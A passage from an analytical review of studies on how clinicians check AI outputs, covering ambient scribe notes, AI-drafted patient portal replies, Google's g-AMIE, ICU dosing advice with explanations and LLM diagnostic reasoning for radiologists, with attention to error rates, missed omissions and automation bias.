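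The 5.3% is probably too low, because it includes only errors that the physicians noticed. If they noticed four out of five drafts with serious errors, the true rate would be 6.7%. They were looking for errors when they filled in the survey, and may read less carefully in routine work. On the other hand, they usually rated the drafts several hours after the visit, when they may have forgotten some of what the patient said.

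### Which parts get edited

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, sorted 713 edits from 200 notes at UC Irvine by content. Two AI scribes drafted the notes for 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. One edit could belong to several categories.

| Content | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | Deleted "EEG not done" |
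| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" became "cramping at night" |
| Medications | 27.3% | "One pump" of Keppra became 500 mg |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% | "Epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 18.9% | Added an earlier visit to a kidney specialist |
| Social context | 17.8% | Added "lives with spouse" |
| Names and personal details | 8.8% | Corrected a misspelled name |
| Lay or technical wording | 7.2% | "Pain" became "myalgia" |
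| Degree of certainty | 4.1% | "Due to" became "likely due to" |

Most edits changed clinical content, not just wording, but they didn't necessarily fix errors. The researchers had no recordings to compare with the drafts, so they couldn't tell whether "cramping at night" restored something the patient had said or added something the clinician already knew. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the table can't show how often clinicians left a wrong dose unchanged.

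Clinicians mainly edited the history of present illness and the assessment and plan. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results from an Australian emergency department, where 23.3% of the 1,143 changes to 248 notes were in the history and 22.9% were in the management plan. Clinicians at Irvine made few edits to the physical exam, but the sample included only 18 AI-drafted exam sections, compared with 149 histories, so they may have read the exam just as carefully.

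### Why clinicians make these edits

Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians about why they edited AI-drafted notes. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned coding, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to read. Most of the 30 used the scribe frequently, so the interviews probably miss the views of clinicians who stopped using it.

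Some of the accuracy problems occurred because other people were in the room. One draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. During another visit, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the scribe included it in the note.

Clinicians also edited drafts to suit the note's purpose. A neurosurgeon explained that an insurer may approve an operation only if the note records a certain number of weeks of physical therapy. An accurate summary of the conversation could omit this, and the surgeon would have to add it. Clinicians also shortened long paragraphs and replaced everyday language with medical terms, for instance writing that the patient denies "melena" rather than "black stool".

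Many clinicians had also changed how they talked during visits. If a patient pointed to a rash, the clinician might say aloud that it was on the right arm so that the scribe would record it. Others named each part of the exam as they did it, or repeated the plan at the end. These habits may produce better drafts that need fewer edits. A hospital that monitors scribes by edit rates alone could then mistake these clinicians for ones who sign without reading.

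### Where the added information comes from

Clinicians in the Australian study added 872 pieces of text to their drafts. According to an automated comparison, 722 of these (83%) were already in the transcript, so the scribe had usually captured the information but left it out of the draft.

Clinicians also draw on information that never reached the scribe. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed the assessment and plan sections from 30,000 visits recorded by a scribe in routine use. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. The clinician may have looked up a test result, noticed something during the exam or spoken to a colleague after the recording ended.

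The two results are compatible because one is a count of additions and the other is a count of notes. The 150 additions in the Australian study that weren't in the transcript would average 0.6 per note, so many notes could have at least one. Both studies used AI to classify the edits and had researchers affiliated with a scribe company.

If a company trains its next model on these unsupported edits, the model can learn to add unsupported content. For example, if a doctor adds a potassium result from the chart to a draft, a model trained on the corrected note without access to the chart learns to write potassium results that aren't in its input. Jeong and colleagues tested this with discharge summaries, which describe a patient's hospital stay. Training on all the edits made the models produce more unsupported content, but removing unsuitable edits first largely avoided the problem.

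However, an AI model made the edits in that experiment, not a doctor. It rewrote the drafts to resemble summaries that hospital clinicians had written for the same patients. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and considered all of them reasonable. Their review shows that a clinician might have made the edits, but not which mistakes doctors find or miss when they check a real discharge summary.

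### Changing how certain a note sounds

Clinicians in the Irvine interviews complained that the scribe often made their tentative diagnoses sound definite. One reported saying "possibly this" and finding it stated as fact in the draft. This can mislead the next doctor, who may stop looking for other explanations.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, checked whether edits corrected this problem. They compared 62,811 drafted sections with the final versions, looking for words that express doubt or confidence. Clinicians' edits made the text more uncertain in 5.48% of sections and more certain in 4.01%. About 90% of sections had no such change.

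Clinicians added doubt more often than they removed it, but not by a wide margin. The most frequent swap was from "likely" to "possibly", and the second was from "or" to "if". The researchers' list of 536 terms includes both "or" and "if", so some of the measured shifts in certainty are probably ordinary rephrasing.

The comparison also leaves out whole sentences that clinicians added, which contained 77,981 of the listed terms, compared with 10,381 in the reworded text. Clinicians may have expressed most of their doubt in these new sentences. The unchanged 90% may not all have been correctly worded either, since a clinician who skimmed past an overconfident diagnosis would leave no edit.

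### Errors in current products

The UC Davis drafts are from 2024, and scribes have changed since then. In a 2026 preprint, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and collected most of the notes in August 2026. Some consultations were recordings, many with actors as patients, and the rest were scenarios the researchers wrote.

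An AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for errors and flagged 13,678 possible ones. After these were filtered for importance, the same model and one from a different company reviewed each remaining candidate, and a third model settled disagreements. The two reviewing models were told to reject a candidate if they could defend doing so. The process accepted 618 findings, which affected 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians then checked small samples without knowing which findings the AI had accepted. One agreed with the AI on 20 of 21 findings and the other on all 12.

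Many of the errors involved allergies, medications or invented personal details. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the draft included an exam section describing the rash. In another consultation, two products' notes listed a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

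The scribes had no access to patient records, which in some hospitals would supply the patient's name and the date. Excluding errors that a record would have prevented, 24.8% of notes still had at least one error. A physician signing 20 such notes a day would get about five drafts with an error. Not all of these errors would be dangerous, so this daily figure isn't comparable with the one serious error a day at UC Davis.

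The rate also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer more lenient instructions, it accepted 79.0% of a sample of candidate errors instead of 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes counted as containing an error. At UC Davis, physicians reported some problem in 32% of drafts, close to the 31.3% here, but the studies' methods were so different that the match may be a coincidence. A hospital choosing between scribes should compare error rates only if the same reviewers counted the errors in the same way.

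### Why omissions are harder to spot

A physician reading a draft with the wrong dose can see the number and recognise the mistake. But if the draft leaves out the patient's weight loss, every sentence may still be correct, so the physician can catch the omission only by remembering the weight loss, perhaps after seeing six more patients.

AI reviewers have trouble detecting omissions even when they have the full transcript. In the companion preprint *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) either removed a fact from accurate notes or inserted an error, then checked whether AI reviewers rated the altered note lower than the original. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the reviewers scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

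Rewording the instructions didn't help much, but making the AI list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did. This replaces the vague question of whether anything is missing with specific ones, such as whether the note mentions weight loss. Even so, the more sensitive version found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

An omission is especially easy to miss when the missing fact still appears elsewhere in the note. In the accurate notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. A finding can disappear from the exam section while the assessment still refers to it, and the note will read normally. Both improved methods failed on cases like this.

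It isn't clear that physicians have the same weakness. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that they may, because noticing that something is missing is harder than correcting something visible. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed drafts with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Physicians know what a complete account of a complaint should include, which may help them notice a gap. The UC Davis physicians also reported more omissions than any other type of error, though their ratings can't show how many they missed.

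In real clinics, where hours may pass between the visit and the review, I think it's plausible that omissions are harder to spot. But the best evidence from human reviewers mentioned here doesn't support this, and the results for AI reviewers are a poor substitute.

### How long it takes to read a draft

In the Australian emergency department study, the scribe produced 44,589 words in 248 notes. At 238 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed, a clinician would need roughly 3.1 hours to read them all, or about 45 seconds a note. Reading 20 notes in a day would take about 15 minutes.

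Nobody timed the clinicians, but 45 seconds is only enough to read a note once, without checking a dose against the chart or thinking about what might be missing. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, 20 notes would take 90 minutes.

Reading the drafts also uses up a good part of the time that a scribe is supposed to save. Akhlaghi and colleagues estimated that an average typist would take 17.4 hours to type all the final notes by hand. With the scribe, generating the drafts would take 0.7 hours, reading them 3.1 and editing them 6.5, a saving of 7.1 hours. The saving would rise to 10.2 hours if the clinician made the same edits without reading the rest, and fall to 4.0 hours if they read at half the speed.

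These totals are approximate, partly because the study's word counts don't add up. Adding 18,140 words to the drafts and deleting 2,274 should give about 60,500 words, but the final notes had 54,140. Even with better numbers, there would still be a trade-off, because the scribe appears to save more time when clinicians read less carefully.

In a much larger American study, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) directly measured how long the same clinicians spent editing AI-assisted and conventional notes in 14 emergency departments. The typical clinician spent 19.2 minutes editing an AI-assisted note and 18.4 minutes editing a conventional one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

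The study's timing excluded the initial writing or dictation of conventional notes, which is the work a scribe is meant to replace, so this result doesn't show that scribes save no time. It also doesn't show how long clinicians spent reading. Timing started only when the clinician typed something or placed the cursor in the text, and it left out pauses of more than a minute. If a clinician read the whole draft before doing either, that time wasn't counted. The study also didn't check the notes for errors, so it can't show whether the editing time was well spent.

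Rebecca Andrews, the physician whose AI scribe described a patient as vegetarian, told TechTarget that scribes mostly replace one task with another: "That saved time has now been replaced with the time that's required to review." She was commenting on a comparison of 11 AI scribes, in which the scribes' notes scored lower than clinicians' own. She also worried that employers who expect greater efficiency will leave clinicians less time to check the notes.

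### Source links, highlighting and separate sign-off

Software could make a draft easier to check. It could let the clinician click a sentence to see or hear the part of the conversation it came from. It could highlight words the AI produced with low confidence. It could also require the clinician to approve each section separately instead of signing the whole note once.

None of the studies discussed here measured whether these features help clinicians catch errors. In their study of edits, Guo and colleagues recommend features that help clinicians quickly verify the details most likely to need checking, but they didn't test any. O'Kane and colleagues mention flags for important terms and likely omissions as possible future developments.

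Source links should work best against invented content. If a clinician clicks on a rash described in the note of a telephone call and finds no examination in the transcript, the error is obvious. A link would help less with the facemask instruction, because the transcript contained the wrong time. The clinician would have to listen to the recording, which some products delete automatically to protect privacy. An omission leaves no sentence to click, so the software would need to list facts from the conversation that are missing from the note, as the better AI reviewers did.

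Checking every link also takes time. If a note has forty sentences and each link takes five seconds to check, checking them all takes more than three minutes, over four times the Australian estimate for reading the note. Most clinicians would therefore have to choose which sentences to check. They could sensibly start with medications, allergies and examinations, given the errors in current products.

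Highlighting the AI's low-confidence statements could help clinicians choose what to check, but only if the errors are among those statements. A high-confidence error would not be highlighted, and clinicians might trust it more than they would in a draft without highlighting. Clinicians at Irvine already choose which sections to insert, and if they also had to sign off on each one separately, the extra click could become as automatic as closing a familiar alert.

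Researchers could test the new feature by planting errors in drafted notes, as they have done with drafted replies to patients, and giving the feature to a random subset of clinicians. The errors would need to include omissions as well as false statements, and the researchers would need to record how long each review took.

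## How clinicians check AI-drafted replies to patients

A patient may act on a mistake in a reply within hours of the clinician sending it, while a mistake in a signed note may sit in the record for months before anyone relies on it. But clinicians usually ignore the drafted reply and write their own.

### From the patient's message to the reply

Patients write through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical record, to ask about symptoms, prescriptions and test results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of language models that draft replies to these messages. Typically, the clinician opens the message in the record system's inbox, finds a draft beneath it, and can edit the draft or start from a blank reply.

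In three live studies, staff left most drafts unused. English and colleagues found that staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts, and Garcia and colleagues reported average use of 20%. Afshar and colleagues found that 27 physicians used 17.5% of drafts. Use rose to 35.8% at a follow-up, after 17 nurses had joined. The nurses may account for much of the rise, because rewriting the model's instructions had not changed how often the physicians used drafts.

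A clinician who "uses" a draft may send it unchanged or keep little more than the greeting. Clinicians in Afshar's study used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, found that clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit before sending. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the draft discussed a patient's knee, elbow, test results and next appointment in 103 words, and the physician's reply was 59 words.

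Drafts have not clearly saved time. Garcia and colleagues found no change in how long clinicians spent reading messages or writing replies, though the clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion fell. Tai-Seale and colleagues studied 10,679 replies and found that physicians with drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and that their replies were longer.

Low use may explain much of this, because clinicians can lose time on drafts they don't use:

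time saved per message = share of drafts used × time saved per used draft − time spent reading the draft

If clinicians spend ten seconds reading each draft and use 20% of them, each used draft must save 50 seconds to make up for the reading time. If they use 35.8%, each must save about 28 seconds. The ten seconds is an assumption, and clinicians who learn to skip the drafts would lose less time.

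### Four drafts with planted errors

Selective use of drafts protects patients only if clinicians reject or correct the dangerous ones. Biro and colleagues tested whether they do in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), the planted-error experiment mentioned earlier in the discussion of drafted notes. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors.

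Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

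At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. On average, they missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. Five noticed the ketoacidosis, and at most seven could have caught each of the other three errors. That makes at most 26 catches out of a possible 80, or at least 67.5% missed, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent. They still imply that about seven physicians caught each of those three errors, and that a misspelled drug name was not much easier to catch than a possible blood clot.

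Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without fixing the error. A hospital that treated any edit as proof of review would count those replies as checked.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy, 70% called them accurate, and 80% said they reduced mental workload. Fifteen considered the drafts safe to use. Only one participant had caught every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a reply that contained one.

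The simulation included only 20 physicians, so a result of five out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Each type of error appeared in only one message, so the results can't show which types physicians usually miss. The physicians may also have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for an answer.

The experiment also can't show how many errors the drafts caused, because every physician worked from drafts and some might have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. A comparison group that wrote replies without drafts would have separated the effect of automation bias from the difficulty of the case. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

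### Which errors clinicians screen out

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) compared the AI drafts that clinicians used with those they discarded, across 1,570 patient messages from Stanford Health Care. Clinicians used only 132 drafts (8.4%), which contained 36 errors, or 0.27 per draft. The 1,438 discarded drafts contained 989 errors, or 0.69 per draft.

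Used drafts were less likely to leave the patient's question partly unanswered, include another patient's data, greet the patient by the wrong name or lack empathy. The largest difference was in incomplete answers, at 8.0 percentage points. But a few subtler errors were slightly more common in used drafts: failing to direct the patient to more urgent care (by 1.1 points), giving incorrect clinical guidance (0.9 points) and omitting advice about when to seek further help (0.4 points).

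If a patient asks two questions and the draft answers only one, the clinician can catch the omission by comparing the draft with the message. But a patient who writes about a swollen leg may not ask whether to go to the emergency department, so the clinician has to think of that independently. Clinicians may therefore be good at rejecting drafts that don't respond to the message and worse at noticing that the patient needs something they didn't ask for.

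This explanation fits Biro's results, and Chen and colleagues had expected the same pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. A difference of 1.1 points among 132 drafts amounts to one or two drafts, which could easily be chance. The evidence for a lower overall error rate in used drafts is much stronger, though the difference may partly reflect easier messages. A simple refill question is easier for the model to answer correctly and for the clinician to approve.

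The study also counted errors in the drafts, not in the replies clinicians sent. A clinician who started from a draft with a missed escalation may have added the warning before sending. The comparison therefore shows which drafts clinicians chose to work from, but not which errors they caught while editing.

An AI checker counted the errors. A physician independently reviewed 100 of the messages and assigned exactly the same error codes as the checker on 50 of them. The checker found errors in 36 drafts, while the physician found them in 57. The checker often missed violations of a clinic's procedures and flagged clear instructions as ambiguous. If it made these mistakes equally often with used and discarded drafts, the comparison between them would still be roughly right, but the study didn't test this.

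### Checking drafts before they appear

Chen and colleagues built the checker to catch errors before a draft reaches the clinician. Its input is the patient's message, the draft, information from the record and up to five similar messages that clinicians have already answered. It first checks whether the draft contains an error, then classifies any error using a list of 59 codes.

The checker did considerably better with the past replies, finding 59 of the 102 errors the physician had identified, compared with 30 without them. It also raised fewer issues that the physician had not, 75 compared with 102. Even with the past replies, it missed 43 errors, and more than half of its findings were wrong by the physician's standard.

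The checker flagged 307 of the 1,570 drafts, about 20%. A hospital could hide flagged drafts, ask the model to rewrite them, or display them with a warning. Hiding them looks safest because the checker is so inaccurate. Clinicians ignore most drafts, so they would lose little if the hospital hid a good one. Warnings would add text to read and would often be false, so clinicians would have the same reason to ignore them as other irrelevant alerts.

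A draft that passed Chen and colleagues' software check would still need careful reading, as treatment plans in Kenya did after AI Consult gave them a green check mark. Chen and colleagues tested their checker only on past messages, so it is unknown whether clinicians would read drafts less carefully if they knew software had already screened them.

### Editing the text or giving instructions

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of answering patients. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers themselves, edited an AI draft directly for others, and for the rest typed instructions such as "remove the first sentence" and let the model revise the draft. Each question was answered in all three ways, by different doctors.

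| Method | Answers edited | Average time per answer | Average time when edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | – | 52.0 seconds | – |
| Direct editing | 23.6% | 27.9 seconds | 50.2 seconds |
| Editing by instruction | 35.4% | 46.4 seconds | 85.3 seconds |

On average, direct editing was much faster than writing, but only because doctors left most drafts unchanged. When they did edit, they took about as long as when they wrote the answer themselves. Judging from the averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unedited. A typical draft had about 350 characters, or 60 words, which takes roughly 15 seconds to read at the speed assumed earlier for notes. The doctors therefore had time to read most drafts once, but had little time to think about what was missing.

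Some unedited answers contained advice the doctors would not have given. One draft said patients could wash their hair in the bath after one week, but the doctor normally recommended two. He left it because it was "not completely wrong". If other doctors do the same, an edit rate will understate how often they disagree with drafts. Another doctor worried that the AI answers "can manipulate our thinking".

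The doctors corrected some clear mistakes. One draft said that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and a doctor changed this to say that they use needles for some steps. Another told patients to fast for six hours, which is unnecessary under local anesthesia. Across both editing methods, though, doctors deleted redundant material 63 times and corrected wrong or ambiguous content only 27 times. They spent much of their effort shortening drafts, which may have left less attention for checking facts.

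Editing by instruction spared doctors from fitting new sentences into the draft, and the three who completed a session on their phones preferred it there. But edited answers took an average of 2.6 instructions each, and the model misapplied at least five instructions. When a doctor told it to remove the third sentence, for example, it removed the second. The screen highlighted every change, which helped doctors catch such mistakes, but highlighting can't expose errors left unchanged from the original draft.

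Other doctors at the hospital rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They judged both kinds of edited draft more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch. They also rated answers edited by instruction as less harmful than directly edited ones, a small but statistically significant difference. These ratings favour using drafts for routine questions, though the answers written from scratch were only about a quarter as long, which probably lowered their scores for completeness. The questions were also general and needed no patient record. A message about a particular patient's new symptoms would be harder to answer and to check.

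### How much of a draft clinicians would keep

If editing a draft takes as long as writing a reply, the time saved depends on how many drafts need no changes. In a Dartmouth College study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how far drafts are from what clinicians would write. They used an AI judge to compare each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message, and did not watch clinicians edit.

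The judge looks for content that appears in both texts. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The study combines them into one score:

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences and the clinician's own reply has five, two of which are already in the draft. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.4 and the score is 0.27. The best result in the study was close to this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given extra instructions, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an average score of 0.26.

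Seegmiller and colleagues interpret such scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing. That may overstate the savings, because the clinician in the invented example is spared writing two sentences but has to read ten and delete eight. The Gemini result also came from 100 partly synthetic messages. On a set of 300 real messages, the researchers' smaller, locally run models averaged no more than 0.14, even after adaptation.

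However, a low score doesn't mean the draft is bad. When the researchers scored one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the average was only 0.24, so the best model matched a clinician's reply about as well as a colleague did. Clinicians differ in what they ask, how much they explain and whether they give patients a backup plan, so no single draft could suit all of them.

The drafts also differed from clinicians' replies in the types of content they contained. An automated classifier estimated how often each type appeared in clinicians' replies and in drafts from the smaller models before adaptation.

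| Content | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medications | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 82% |

Clinicians often asked for more information where the models gave an assessment and a plan. The study's design may explain some of this difference, because paid experts wrote many of the clinician replies after the researchers gave them these categories as a guide. Training the models on examples built around the same categories raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%.

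Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI drafted a reply suggesting that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A clinician who reads only for false statements might find nothing wrong with the draft.

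According to the same release, physicians may spend more time editing drafts than writing replies, but the study did not measure time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and one of the researchers, guesses that a draft offers a substantial benefit only if clinicians need to edit less than 30% of it. Gemini's precision of 0.20 implies that they would have to remove about 80%. Burdick also says that physicians he works with save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, so it might be better for a hospital to offer drafts only for messages that need a brief answer.

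### Reviewing an AI interview in g-AMIE

An inbox draft responds to whatever the patient wrote, but Google's experimental system g-AMIE first interviews the patient by text, then drafts a clinical note and a message with a diagnosis and plan. It is not allowed to give individual medical advice during the interview, so the patient receives none until a physician has reviewed the case. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested it in 60 simulated cases with actors as patients (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025).

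Ten physicians helped design the review screen. It shows the patient's main complaint at the top, the interview transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the proposed message on the right. The note has separate, editable sections for the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. The physician must then approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The reviewers were 20 primary care physicians who did not know whether an AI or a clinician had conducted each interview. They accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. This figure isn't comparable to the far lower rates at which clinicians use inbox drafts, because these reviewers had to approve a message or arrange another consultation, while a clinician with an inbox draft can open a blank reply and answer in a sentence.

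Reviewers often edited drafts substantially before accepting them. In 55% of g-AMIE's cases, they saw no clinically significant reason to change the patient message. In half of the cases, they saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan section of the note, and they often added tests or directed the patient to more urgent care. The reviewers also consistently corrected invented details, according to the researchers' review of the edits.

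However, a separate group of physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and reduced it in 21.7%. They also judged that the reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. A hospital that tracked only the 93.3% acceptance rate would miss both problems.

Some of this may be disagreement between physicians rather than poor review. The reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by removing the justification for the diagnosis, and the judges may have wanted that material kept. The reviewers also had no specific training for the task. Reviewing took about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study took for a complete text consultation, but the reviewers said in interviews that it was demanding. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the research and employed the researchers.

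The transcript lets a physician check what the patient said, but it is less helpful for noticing what the AI failed to ask. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the examiners had listed for each case. The human interviewers covered fewer, and a good clinician would not need to ask about every listed sign. But a reviewer checking for important missing questions had to think of them without help from the screen, then request a follow-up consultation to get the answers.

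## Treatment and diagnostic advice: explanations and the order of judgement

AI systems that recommend a dose or a diagnosis often give reasons, such as the test results that most influenced the recommendation. These reasons are meant to help clinicians notice when the recommendation is wrong. That can work only if clinicians read the reasons and the reasons look less convincing when the advice is bad.

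### Where intensive care physicians looked

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The room had a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In each of six scenarios, the physician assessed a patient with sepsis and chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and the physician could change the doses.

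The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones that called for far too much or too little of a drug. The explanations covered how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how it would change the patient's predicted risk of death, which five measurements mattered most, and which three past cases had most influenced the system.

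Nagendran and colleagues found no clear sign that physicians turned to the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe. Physicians' eyes rested on the explanations an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, so they evidently noticed that something was odd.

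By the researchers' own calculation, the study was too small to detect a difference in how much physicians looked at the explanations, so the result isn't good evidence that there was none. If 94 and 75 are average fixations per explanation, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations on the screen, or 29%. The researchers' claim that the increase came almost entirely from the recommendation itself then seems too strong.

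The explanations were also identical for safe and unsafe advice in the same scenario, so the explanation alone could not have helped a physician tell which advice was unsafe. The experiment therefore can't show whether a better explanation would have exposed the error.

Physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at each one. They rated the past cases lowest, at 1.4, yet looked at them more than at any other explanation relative to the space each took up. The past cases contained the most text, so physicians may have looked at them longer because they took more effort to read. A hospital would therefore learn little from a satisfaction survey about which explanations its doctors read.

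### How often physicians stopped unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the prescribing decisions from what appears to be the same experiment, so its gaze results don't independently confirm the earlier ones. The experiment had 38 participants, and the eye tracking worked for 19 of them.

After each recommendation, physicians said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the doses automatically. They would have stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Including requests for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. The abstract compares 92% with 29%, but the 29% excludes those requests, so 83% is the fairer comparison.

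The physicians received 76 unsafe recommendations between them. They would have let about 13 go ahead, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for help.

Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations, and senior physicians stopped 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. But juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. When those requests are counted, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. The juniors' 94% depends on a senior colleague being available and giving the right answer, which may be a poor assumption at night.

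In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave way and let the unsafe recommendation go ahead.

Physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They probably didn't need to, because the researchers had made the unsafe doses extreme. A moderately wrong dose would be harder to spot without rechecking the patient. The physicians also had no time pressure, and a researcher asked them directly whether they would stop the AI. Clinicians on real wards have neither advantage, so the 83% is probably too high for ordinary mistakes.

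### Measuring how far advice moves a dose

A physician can also follow advice partway. Both papers measure this with the same formula:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

Suppose a physician plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees advice to give 300, and settles on 150. The influence score is (150 − 100) ÷ (300 − 100), or 0.25. A score of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the initial dose matches the advice, the formula divides by zero and gives no score.

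The influence score also doesn't show how much the dose changed. If a physician plans to give 0.20 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute and the influence is 0.25, advice to give 0.24 raises the dose by 0.01, while advice to give 0.52 raises it by 0.08. Festor and colleagues report the same average changes, 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice, although the influence scores did not differ significantly between the two. Extreme advice can therefore do more damage than moderate advice even if physicians are equally cautious about both.

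Like an edit rate, influence doesn't show whether a physician who kept the original dose considered the advice or never looked at the screen. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong link between how often physicians looked at the screen and how much the advice influenced them. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians.

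### Whether reasons help doctors reject a wrong diagnosis

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to check than a list of influential measurements. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI advice. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

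Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. The ranked list gave no clear benefit over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their results on how often radiologists followed the advice do not fully support that.

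| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | Followed a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 30.6% | 90.1% | 81.2% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first answer) | 80.0% | 87.7% | 75.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% | 90.8% | 94.0% |

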